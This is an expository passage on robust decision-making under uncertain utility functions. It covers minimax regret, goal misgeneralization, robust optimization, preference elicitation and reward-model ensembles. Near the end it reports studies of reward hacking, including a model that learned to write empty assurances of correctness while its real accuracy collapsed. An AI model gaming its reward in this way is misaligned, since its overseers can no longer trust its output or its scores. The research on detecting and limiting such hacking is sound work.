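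Zhang and colleagues report that their algorithm was much faster than a more exhaustive search in simulated navigation, and chose better questions than the best known heuristic. Their follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), covers cases where no policy is known to be safe. The method tries to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, by asking about as few features as possible.

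This method protects against harmful side effects by treating unknown features as locked, and the robot uses regret only to choose what to ask. A poor question therefore wastes time but doesn't permit a harmful side effect. This is safer than using minimax regret to choose between A and R. As with the forgotten lava, however, the robot can't ask about a feature that its model leaves out, such as a cat that could escape through an open door.

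### Regret over situations instead of rewards

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule against a different kind of proxy. Suppose a designer rewards a simulated mouse for reaching cheese, but in training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze. The mouse may learn to go to the corner, and will keep doing so when the cheese is somewhere else. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was correct, but the mouse learned a proxy because going to the corner nearly always led to the cheese in training.

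A maze is "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for reaching the corner falls more than C short of the best true return. Let α be the share of such mazes in training and β the larger share after deployment, with returns between 0 and 1. The first theorem covers training that gets average return within ε of the best possible. If α is at most ε, some policy meets this standard, yet after deployment it pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than βC short of the best true return on average. This policy heads for the corner in every maze. It loses nothing in ordinary training mazes and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average training loss is at most α. With α at 1%, β at 100% and C at 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.5 after deployment.

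The second theorem concerns training that minimizes the greatest regret over all possible mazes. If a policy's greatest regret is within ε of the minimum, its true return is within ε of the best possible for any mix of mazes it is later run on. The proof assumes the agent can observe which maze it is in. One policy can then act optimally in every maze, so the minimum is zero, and a policy within ε of it has a return at most ε below the best possible in any maze. If the agent can't observe everything relevant, the guarantee weakens by the unavoidable regret.

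The first theorem allows an average shortfall of ε, while the second allows a shortfall of ε in the worst maze, which is much harder to achieve. The second theorem shows that meeting this stricter standard would be enough, but not that training can meet it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of grid maze, varying the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Standard training drew mazes at random from a fixed mix. The regret-based methods stored mazes where the agent's estimated regret was high and trained the agent on them. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also made edited copies of the stored mazes.

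- With the cheese usually in the corner, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing. Every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares.
- With the cheese usually on a dish, standard training already succeeded at about 1%. At much lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of it did worse than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.
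- In the third task, the mouse needed keys to open chests, and could learn to collect keys for their own sake. Standard training again needed about 10%, but it did better than ACCEL when ACCEL had to estimate regret from experience.

The last result shows how much the method depends on an accurate estimate of the best achievable return. The estimate was the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a maze. In mazes with few chests, the agent seldom did well by chance, so the estimate was too low and regret was underestimated. When a separate algorithm calculated the true maximum, ACCEL succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share of distinguishing mazes tested. When the share was zero, it succeeded only if its edits could create such mazes.

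Maximin fails in these mazes because some of them are impossible. If walls surround the cheese, every policy scores zero in that maze, so all policies have the same lowest score and maximin gives the mouse no reason to learn. Regret in an impossible maze is also zero, because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that maximizes regret ignores it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the adversary with one that minimized return. In the corner task, about 80% of its stored mazes were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary mazes. Agents trained against it failed even in ordinary mazes.

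The regret in these experiments ranges over environments, with a single reward function, so they don't test minimax regret over a set of reward functions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they assume the reward is reliable in every environment, and warn that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly the rare situations that the adversary seeks out. If the reward ignored whether the mouse damaged the maze, the adversary would find mazes where the mouse was slow to reach the cheese, and training would make the mouse faster without teaching it to avoid damaging the maze.

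## Designing the set and paying for robustness

A designer must choose the set of functions before applying any of the rules for acting on it, from unanimity to minimax regret. Adding a function that nobody would seriously defend can change what each rule selects. Researchers in operations research, which applies mathematics to planning problems such as scheduling and investment, have faced a similar choice since the 1970s. In robust optimization, a branch of the field, the uncertain items are usually numbers such as costs, weights or returns, and the uncertainty set contains the values they might take. The optimizer applies the maximin rule, choosing the solution with the best worst-case objective among those that satisfy the problem's constraints for every member of the set.

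Researchers in this field have found that a small sacrifice often gives a lot of protection. But their calculations depend on how measurement errors behave, and errors about values may behave differently.

### Why an optimum is fragile

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) introduces the issue using PILOT4, a standard test problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Many of its coefficients are numbers such as −15.79081 that look like measurements or forecasts and are probably accurate to only three or four digits. If the uncertain coefficients in one constraint are wrong by up to 0.1%, the solution that was optimal for the stated coefficients can miss the constraint by as much as about 450% of the required value. With independent random errors of that size, it violates the constraint half the time and misses by more than 150% in 18% of trials.

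The optimal solution meets this constraint exactly, which leaves no slack for error. It also multiplies some of the uncertain coefficients by thousands, which magnifies small errors. A search that treats the coefficients as exact does not penalize either feature. Likewise, an optimizer that treats a proxy as exact gives no extra credit to an option that would still be good if the proxy were slightly wrong.

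### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

Suppose a decision depends on n uncertain numbers. Let ξᵢ be the error in the i-th number, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let aᵢ be the damage to the decision when that error is at its worst. The total damage is the sum of aᵢξᵢ. The three classic uncertainty sets differ in which combinations of errors they allow:

| Set | Errors it allows | Largest total damage | What a linear program becomes |
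|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Every error at its limit at once | Sum of all the aᵢ | Another linear program |
| Ellipsoid of radius Ω | Errors whose squares add up to at most Ω² | Ω × √(sum of aᵢ²) | A conic quadratic program |
| Budget Γ | Errors within their limits whose sizes add up to at most Γ | Sum of the Γ largest aᵢ, if Γ is a whole number | A somewhat larger linear program |

The box is the oldest uncertainty set. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, let each column of coefficients in a linear program vary within a convex set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, call the result extremely conservative because it amounts to setting every coefficient to its worst value at once. They prefer ellipsoids, which exclude the corners of the box, where many errors are extreme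 together. This produces a conic quadratic program, which is harder to solve than a linear one, but known methods solve it in polynomial time.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed the budget in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The designer chooses a number Γ and protects against any Γ of the n coefficients reaching their extremes together. Protection ranges from none at Γ = 0 to the whole box at Γ = n.

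For example, take 200 independent, symmetric errors of at most 1, with every aᵢ equal to 1. The box guards against a total of 200. Independent errors mostly cancel, however, and the chance that their total exceeds Γ is at most

exp(−Γ²/2n).

With n = 200 and Γ = 43, this is exp(−1,849/400), or about 1%. A designer who accepts that risk can therefore guard against 43 instead of 200. The budget needed for a given risk grows only as the square root of n, so the reduction is larger when there are more errors. With 20,000 errors, a budget of about 429 gives the same 1% bound, while the box guards against 20,000.

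The bound is also conservative. If each error is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the actual chance of exceeding 43 is about 0.1%.

An ellipsoid of radius 3.04 also guards against a total of 43 in this example, and its bound, exp(−Ω²/2), is also about 1%. The two sets differ when some errors matter more than others. Suppose one error can do 100 units of damage and the other 199 can do 1 each. The budget of 43 guards against 142 units. The ellipsoid guards against 307, although the errors would do only 299 if all of them were at their limits. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's method covers intersections of ellipsoids, so a designer can remove such impossible cases by intersecting the ellipsoid with the box.

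With any of these sets, a favourable error in one constraint cannot make up for an unfavourable error in another, because each constraint has to hold in every case. Suppose the medical practice requires a change to keep both u1 and u2 at 4 or more, and knows that whenever its prediction for u1 is too high, its prediction for u2 is too low by the same amount. It must still leave room for the worst error on each function separately.

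The shape of the set matters more when the decision consists of yes-or-no choices, such as which items to pack or which roads to take. *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* (2017) explains that optimizing against a budgeted set means solving several problems of the original type, and that their number is roughly proportional to n, the number of yes-or-no choices. If the original problem is solvable in polynomial time, so is the robust one. But with a finite list of possible cost vectors, every non-trivial problem of this kind becomes NP-hard, according to *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng, 2026). A list of a few utility functions can therefore be harder to optimize against than a budgeted set with infinitely many members.

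### What protection costs

The price of robustness is the nominal value that the designer gives up for protection. Nominal value is what a solution would be worth if every estimate were right.

Bertsimas and Sim measured this price in a knapsack problem, where the task is to pack the most valuable selection from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. Each item had an estimated weight between 20 and 29, and its true weight could differ from the estimate by up to 10%. Ignoring the errors gave a total value of 5,592. Protecting against every error at once reduced it to 5,283, a price of 5.5%. A budget of 36.8 gave 5,506, a price of only 1.54%, and kept the chance of exceeding the weight limit to at most 0.57%. (They used a sharper bound than the exponential one, which would give 3.4%.)

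The loss from robustness has been similarly small in other problems. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) studied 90 problems from the collection that includes PILOT4. In 13 of them, errors of 0.01% could make the nominal solution miss a constraint by more than 50%. Protecting against errors of 0.1% reduced the objective value by less than 1% in every problem. The loss can be this small when many solutions are almost as good as the optimum and some of them are much less sensitive to errors. It can be much larger when good alternatives are scarce. In the booking example, choosing the receptionist (C) over same-day appointments (A) lowers u1 by 15 points.

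The loss in nominal value also overstates the real sacrifice if the estimates are wrong, because the nominal optimum won't then deliver its nominal value. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis tested this in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) on portfolios of 10 assets, using 300 months of past returns. They compared three kinds of robust solution with an exact method that minimized the probability of losing money for a given expected return. On the original data, the exact method's probability of loss was at most 2 or 3 percentage points below that of the better robust solutions, and the budgeted portfolios looked too cautious. They then changed each return by a random amount of up to 1%. The exact method's probability of loss rose by as much as 5 or 6 points, while the budgeted portfolios hardly changed. With changes of up to 2%, at least one robust method always beat the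 exact one. Each of these was a single random trial, though they say such results are typical.

The exact method was also much slower. It took about 5.2 hours to solve 8 problems, whereas the robust methods solved 600 in under 10 minutes.

### Sets built from data

Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets all need a centre and a size. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, derive both from past observations, which they assume are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The designer uses a statistical test to find which distributions are compatible with the data, then builds a set that works for all of them. If a solution satisfies a constraint throughout the set, it will satisfy it under the true distribution with at least some chosen probability, such as 99%. The sets can reflect skewed or correlated errors, and they shrink as the data accumulate. For many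 common kinds of constraint, the robust problem can still be solved in polynomial time.

Sometimes a designer has a list of past cases and wants to protect against exactly those. Because optimizing against the list may be intractable, Fairbrother and colleagues replace it with a budgeted set and calculate two factors. α is how far one must scale up the listed costs for mixtures of them to cover the budgeted set, and β is how far one must scale up the budgeted set to cover the list. If costs are non-negative, the resulting solution's worst cost over the list is at most αβ times the lowest possible. In their illustration the factors are 1.18 and 1.32, so the worst cost is at most 56% above that minimum. Calculating α is NP-hard, but in their experiments quick approximate methods found sets with guarantees close to the best possible.

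The optimizer may also fit its decision to errors in the data, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Suppose it has to pick 200 of 400 equally good items, and each item's estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. It will pick mostly items whose estimates are too high, so the estimates will usually overstate the total value of its picks by around 190. The 1% bound for a budget of 43 does not hold for these items, because it assumes that the 200 items were chosen without regard to their errors. The box still works because it allows for every combination of errors.

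The same problem affects more elaborate sets. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) points out that a guarantee for each fixed decision need not hold for a decision optimized on the same sample. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) makes the related point that even if each possible action's set of predicted outcomes is reliable on its own, the set for the action the decision-maker chooses may not be. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to shape the set to give good decisions and then adjust it on an independent dataset to restore the guarantee.

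### Sets of utility functions from people's answers

Preference robust optimization applies these methods to utility functions. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (Armbruster and Delage, 2015) assumes the designer knows only some facts about a person's utility function, such as which of two lotteries she prefers or that she is risk-averse. The set contains every utility function that fits these facts, and the optimizer can choose the option with the highest worst-case expected utility.

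Suppose the outcomes are amounts of money from £0 to £100, and every utility function in the set assigns 0 to £0 and 1 to £100, which gives them a common scale. If the designer knows only that a person is risk-averse and prefers more money to less, a coin toss between £25 and £75 has a worst-case expected utility of 0.5. The person then says she prefers a sure £50 to a 60% chance of £100 (and otherwise nothing), so £50 must have a utility of at least 0.6. Risk aversion then implies that £25 has a utility of at least 0.3 and £75 at least 0.8, which raises the coin toss's worst-case expected utility to 0.55. Each answer can only remove functions from the set, so an option's worst-case expected utility never falls.

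*Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) uses questions of this kind, each comparing a sure amount with a gamble, to shrink the set and make the robust choice less cautious. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) extends the approach to products with several features. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) replaces the assumption that people maximize expected utility with cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and distort probabilities, for instance by giving small chances too much weight. Someone who buys a lottery ticket may value the prize very highly or may overweight her chance of winning it. A joint set of value and distortion functions can allow for both explanations until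 further answers distinguish between them.

These methods are designed for preferences that are complete but unknown. The first assumption in the 2026 work on products with several features is that a unique true utility function exists and the answers contain no errors. The 2025 method also assumes a true function, and it lets the designer record either answer when the person is indifferent. This is harmless if a true function exists, because a function that scores two options equally is consistent with both answers.

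The same method can do a lot of harm when the person's preferences have gaps. Suppose the partners in the practice accept any weight on u1 between 0.2 and 0.6, and the system asks them to choose between two options that score equally at 0.4. They can't rank these options, but they have to answer. Whichever option they choose, the system discards half of the weights they accept. If each question halves the remaining range, ten answers will leave about a thousandth of the original range. The system will then treat the partners' values as almost perfectly precise.

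Checking the answers for consistency wouldn't reveal the mistake. A 2013 method by Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair allows for a limited number of wrong answers. But each question above splits only the weights that the earlier answers left, so either reply is consistent with those answers. The partners need to be able to report that two options are incomparable, as Benavoli and colleagues propose, and the system should then keep weights on both sides of 0.4.

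### Starting from a target

Choosing the size of the set is hard even when a true parameter exists. *Compromise Solutions for Robust Combinatorial Optimization with Variable-Sized Uncertainty* (2016) argues that decision-makers usually lack the expertise to do this. It instead looks for a solution whose worst-case performance is good on average over sets of many sizes.

In robust satisficing, the decision-maker specifies an acceptable result instead of the size of an uncertainty set. The optimizer then looks for the option that can tolerate the most error before it misses that target. One version, summarized in *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023), finds the largest uncertainty set over which a single option always meets the target. Another version lets the option miss the target by at most a fixed multiple of the parameters' distance from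 their nominal values. The smallest multiple that works is the option's fragility. The target has to be less ambitious than the best nominal result, and *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) gives conditions under which tractable approximations have a solution for every such target. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) applies the fragility version to predictions, using the distance between the forecast and the real outcome.

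In the booking example, suppose the nominal function puts equal weight on u1 and u2. If the target is a score of 5, both versions select C, which scores 5 at every weight. A target of 6 rules out C, as well as named doctors (B), which scores 5.5 at the nominal weight. A meets the target down to a weight of 0.26 on u1. R, the drop-in clinic that keeps no records and scores 200 on u1 and −50 on u2, meets it down to 0.22. The version that maximizes the size of the set therefore selects R.

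The fragility version selects A, because it also counts the size of the shortfall. At a weight of 0 on u1, A misses the target by 5 points and R misses it by 56. That weight is 0.5 away from the nominal one, so dividing each shortfall by 0.5 gives a fragility of 10 for A and 112 for R.

A modest target can protect against Goodhart failures, because a nominal score above the target only gives the optimizer more room for error. But R shows that this extra room can still give the optimizer a strong reason to seek very high scores. An enormous score on one function lets an option tolerate large changes in the weights, even if that score is mistaken. The method also requires a nominal function, which is easy to justify as a best estimate but hard to justify if no member of the set is more correct than the others.

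### When the uncertain numbers are values

Suppose the 200 errors in the earlier example are in the weights a utility function gives to 200 features of an outcome. If the same people chose all the weights, or one learning system inferred them from the same data, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Even a small correlation can invalidate the probability bound. With errors of +1 or −1 and a correlation of 0.05 between each pair, the standard deviation of the total rises from about 14 to 47. The chance of exceeding 43 is then about 18%, assuming the total is roughly normal, instead of at most 1%. If a shared cause always gives all the errors the same sign, the total is 200 half the time, and only the full box gives protection.

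Holding back some data is also less helpful. New judgments from the same people can correct for an optimizer's overfitting to random errors in their earlier answers, but not for a consideration those people always overlook, because it is missing from both sets of answers.

The set is also hard to calibrate because nobody observes the correct utility of an outcome. A company that forecasts demand can compare its forecasts with actual sales and choose a set that would have contained 99% of past outcomes, but there is no similar record for values. This is why Liu and colleagues had no direct way to measure the correlation that determined the size of their set of reward functions. A designer can check how often the set agrees with new judgments, but that measures how well it predicts judgments, which are themselves a proxy.

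Operations researchers have met milder forms of this difficulty. Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that PILOT4 has one particular set of true coefficients, so a probability distribution for them probably makes no sense. They also doubt that a probabilistic guarantee means much to someone who chooses only once, such as a person whose retirement depends on a pension fund. They see this as a reason to use robust optimization, because a designer can choose a set without probabilities and enlarge it to be safe. Engineers similarly make the bars of a bridge 30% to 50% thicker than their calculations require. But a designer who chooses a set this way has to defend it directly, because no figure such as 1% shows how much protection it gives.

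Ben-Tal and colleagues still assume that the true coefficients exist and that the set should contain them. If values are indeterminate, no true utility function exists, so the set cannot have a 99% chance of containing it. The set is correct if it contains all the acceptable functions and no others. Enlarging it further as a precaution can make the optimizer treat options as unranked when the values do rank them.

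The price of robustness also no longer has a single meaning, because C's regrets of 15 points on u1 and 5 on u2 both count as the price of choosing it. If one of these functions is the best estimate of a correct one, the designer can report the regret on that function as the price. If both are acceptable, the practice gives up a different amount on each.

The shapes of the sets are still useful because they don't depend on probabilities. Suppose an admissible function has weights for ten features, and people agree on an acceptable range for each weight but think it unreasonable to put more than three weights at the extremes of their ranges. A budget of 3 describes roughly this set, and the optimizer can use the same efficient methods as before. But people would have to choose the budget by judging which combinations of weights are reasonable, since the bound that justified a budget of 43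 for 200 measurement errors doesn't support a budget of 3 here.

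## What happens when the set is wrong

A designer who can't calibrate the admissible set against observed values can get it wrong in three ways. Every function may omit something that matters. The functions may all include it but give it too narrow a range of weights. Or the set may be so wide that it contains valuations nobody holds. In the first two cases, the optimizer can do harm that every function scores as an improvement. A set that is too wide usually makes the optimizer too cautious, though under some rules it has the opposite effect.

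### A boundary drawn too tightly

Suppose an outcome contains an amount a of something good and b of something bad, and its value is a − λb, where λ is the number of units of the good thing needed to make up for one unit of the bad. The designer decides that any λ between 1 and 2 is acceptable. The optimizer then finds a trade that produces 2.05 units of the good thing for each extra unit of the bad, and it can repeat it up to T times.

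The total gain from T trades is (2.05 − λ)T, which is 1.05T when λ is 1 and 0.05T when λ is 2. Every function in the set scores the trade as a gain, so the unanimity rule permits it, and maximin repeats it as often as possible. But if the range of λ should have extended to 2.1, each trade loses 0.05 at that value, so ten trades lose half a point and ten thousand lose 500. The optimizer still calculates a guaranteed gain of 500 from those ten thousand trades, because it uses the lowest score in the set. Unanimity guarantees a gain only under the functions in the set, so a small error in the upper limit on λ can hide a large loss.

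Searching harder also leads the optimizer to trades like this one, because it takes the most favourable trades first. Once it has used up those that yield more than 2.1, the only trades left that count as improvements under the set yield between 2 and 2.1.

The damage is much smaller when returns diminish. Suppose the first unit of b produces 3 units of a, and the yield falls by 0.01 with each further unit. A maximin optimizer stops after 100 units, when the yield reaches 2. If λ is really 2.1, it should have stopped after 90, but the extra 10 units only reduce its total gain from 40.5 to 40.

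### A value that no function records

In the booking example, hiring another receptionist (C) was the only single change that improved on the present system (Q) on both functions. Suppose the practice can pay for the post only by closing its front desk, so that patients who can't use a telephone can no longer book. A third function, u3, gives most weight to those patients:

| Option | u1 | u2 | u3 |
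|---|---|---|---|
| Q: present system | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A: same-day only | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| B: named doctor | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| C: receptionist | 5 | 5 | −50 |
| E: clumsier A | 19 | 0 | 4 |

With only u1 and u2, the unanimity rule moves the practice from Q to C, and maximin also picks C. If the designer adds u3, both rules select Q. Minimax regret and E-admissibility avoid C even without u3, but only because C scores modestly on u1 and u2, so they would avoid it even if closing the desk harmed nobody.

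Leaving out a value is like setting its weight λ to 0 in every function. The optimizer will then accept any amount of harm to that value for the slightest gain elsewhere.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when it is disastrous to optimize a proxy that omits some of what a person values. In its model, a person wants more of every attribute of the world, but raising any attribute uses limited resources. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. A robot maximizes a continuous proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy.

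That final state need not be bad, because the omitted attributes might matter little. The second theorem gives the condition under which it is bad. For every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, each unit of an attribute costs at least some fixed amount, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

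Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below 0. Utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are 0, and utility falls to 14.1. The loss is modest only because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0.

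A set gives no protection if all its functions omit the same attribute. The minimum of several continuous, increasing functions of the same attributes is also continuous and increasing in them, so a maximin optimizer is still maximizing a proxy of the kind the theorem covers. Under the unanimity rule, an optimizer can keep lowering the omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise every score until that attribute reaches its minimum.

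Including every attribute in the proxy removes the worst failures but doesn't guarantee a good result. The robot would no longer have a free source of resources, so the theorem wouldn't apply, but the weights could still be wrong. In the content example, weights of 1.2 on revenue and engagement and 0.8 on the other two lead to a utility of 19.6, close to the best possible 20. But the trade at 2.05 went wrong even though every function included both a and b, because the returns from the trade never diminished.

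### Valuations that nobody holds

If nobody would defend u3, the practice was right to choose C, and adding u3 is the mistake. The scores are the same whether or not u3 belongs in the set, so the designer has to find out whether anyone could reasonably hold that valuation.

Under the unanimity rule, one indefensible function can block every improvement. If the range for λ ran up to 5, the optimizer would reject a trade that produced 4 units of a for each unit of b given up, although everyone would accept it. Maximin is equally vulnerable, because an extreme function often gives the lowest score and so determines the choice by itself.

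Maximality and E-admissibility become more permissive as the set grows. Suppose a designer adds a function that counts time on hold as contact with the practice, and E, the clumsier version of A, scores highest on it. E is then no longer worse than A on every function, and both rules permit it. Adding doubtful functions to be safe therefore makes choices less cautious under these two rules, although it makes them more cautious under the unanimity rule.

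A set that is too wide is often easier to notice than one that is too narrow, because the optimizer rejects changes that everyone wants. When the set is too narrow or omits a value, all the functions can rank a harmful change as an improvement, and nothing looks wrong until somebody sees the harm.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Researchers working on language models have tested a version of this problem with ensembles of reward models.

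Early results were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained groups of five smaller models on its preferences, sometimes reversing a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They combined the smaller models' scores by taking the average or by using one of two more cautious rules, the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When the system picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, the cautious rules produced no Goodhart failure, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the failure, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times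 as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Coste and colleagues observe that taking the lowest score works as long as at least one member of the set does not overestimate the reward. Their experiment made this condition easier to meet, because the members learned from labels produced by the same model that defined the correct answer, so no value could be missing from the labels.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, mostly used human preferences and got more mixed results. They compared groups of reward models that shared the same initial training on general text with groups whose members each had that training separately, from a different random starting point. On a summarization task, the system picked the best of several candidate summaries, and a larger reward model compared its choice with the original model's summary. The chosen summary won 85.3%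 of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a group that shared initial training and 90% with a group trained separately from the start. They also had to pull the scores towards a common zero before combining them.

The members still shared some errors, and training exploited them. About 8% of answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were formatted as lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were. Summaries became twice as long when the reward was for quality, and shorter and less specific when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty near the cases they were trained to distinguish, but that further away all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This explanation fits the ensemble's more limited success in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

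More recent work has tried sets whose members differ more. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on school mathematics without giving it the answers. Its reward was the probability that an evaluating model would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but after much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from different model families, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. One of the four was the model in training, and they didn't try using the lowest verdict as the reward, a more cautious rule that might have done better. But most of the evaluators endorsed the solutions that raised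 the reward.

Averaging helps only to the extent that errors cancel. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a bound under which gains on a proxy carry over to the true reward when the two are close on the original model's outputs, and uses it to explain why ensembles can help. An average doesn't get closer to the true reward by including more models with the same error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure this with an effective number of judges. If J judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

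J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat better, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in its scores looks like an error that all four judges share.

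Ensembling did help in a separate test on 120 mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. Five judges together picked a correct answer 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges did on average. Their scores also overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores, including taking the lowest, was clearly better at picking correct answers than a plain average. The weak model that wrote the candidates got only 3% of them right, so these differences may not hold elsewhere.

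Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by 5 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 5 points better and no judge had made that error. A shared error can therefore be large even when the judges mostly agree. Searching more candidates makes the problem worse. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the bound on how much the average overstates the winning answer includes a term that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises that term by about 73%.

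### Margins, diversity and limits on optimization

The most obvious repair is a safety margin, which works better on the weights than on the score. In the λ example, suppose the optimizer may act only if every function gains at least 1 point. The trade at 2.05 fails this test when T is below 20 but passes when T is larger, which is when it does more harm. If the designer instead extends the range for λ to 2.2, the trade fails at any scale. One drawback is that the wider range also rules out a trade at 2.15, which would be an improvement on every acceptable valuation if the correct limit is 2.1. Neither margin reveals a missing value, because u1 and u2 don't measure what happens to patients who can't use a telephone, however they are weighted.

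When the set is missing a value, it needs more diverse functions, and the source of the judgments matters more than the number of functions. The partners could supply another hundred functions without producing u3, but one patient who depends on the front desk might supply it immediately. Training reward models from different random starting points helps, but the models still learn from the same people's preferences.

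Including a correct member may also help little if the others outvote it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. These were legal questions with known answers, not judgments of value, but a correct utility function can likewise be outweighed when a designer averages the set. The unanimity rule would let that one correct member block a bad change.

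Limiting optimization reduces losses even when the designer doesn't know what is wrong with the set. If the optimizer may repeat the trade at 2.05 only ten times, it can lose at most half a point as measured by the excluded valuation. The penalty in Coste and colleagues' experiment similarly kept the system near its original behaviour. But such limits do little when a single small step, such as closing the front desk, causes the harm.

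Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can safely increase a suitable proxy for some attributes if it leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. They acknowledge that this is hard, because the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. They also consider a designer who assumes the worst about how the robot will pursue its proxy. This designer's only safe choice is to switch the robot off at once, since it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. To get any benefit, the designer has to assume something about the robot, for instance that it reduces omitted attributes only when this helps the proxy.

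### Revising the set

A designer can plan to add missing values as they are discovered, instead of trying to foresee them all. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract, which can't specify what to do in every circumstance. People fill the gaps in contracts with help from external structures, such as the law, and the paper proposes research on building AI that can do something similar.

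Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly revising the proxy can work in their model. At each review, the person puts into the proxy the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources. In the content example, these are revenue and engagement at the start, when both are scarce. Once all four attributes equal 5, none gives more than the others, and the person should stop the robot because the original proxy would now do harm. The guarantee requires that reviews are frequent relative to the robot's speed, that the robot wastes nothing and doesn't obstruct the reviews, and that the person can see the level of every attribute. It doesn't help with a value that the person also overlooks during the reviews.

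The evidence that prompts a revision has to come from outside the set. Rentschler and Roberts found that showing the evaluator the true answer to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse, whereas using four evaluators without answers had not. Such evidence is much harder to get when there is no answer to look up. Afrin and Shihab compared two independent reference judges from different model families. The judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, so it would be unclear which judge to use for corrections.

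Searching for situations where the functions disagree doesn't solve this either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could rely on a correct reward in the mazes their method sought out. But a search based only on u1 and u2 would find options like A and B, on which the two functions conflict, and nothing would direct it to C.

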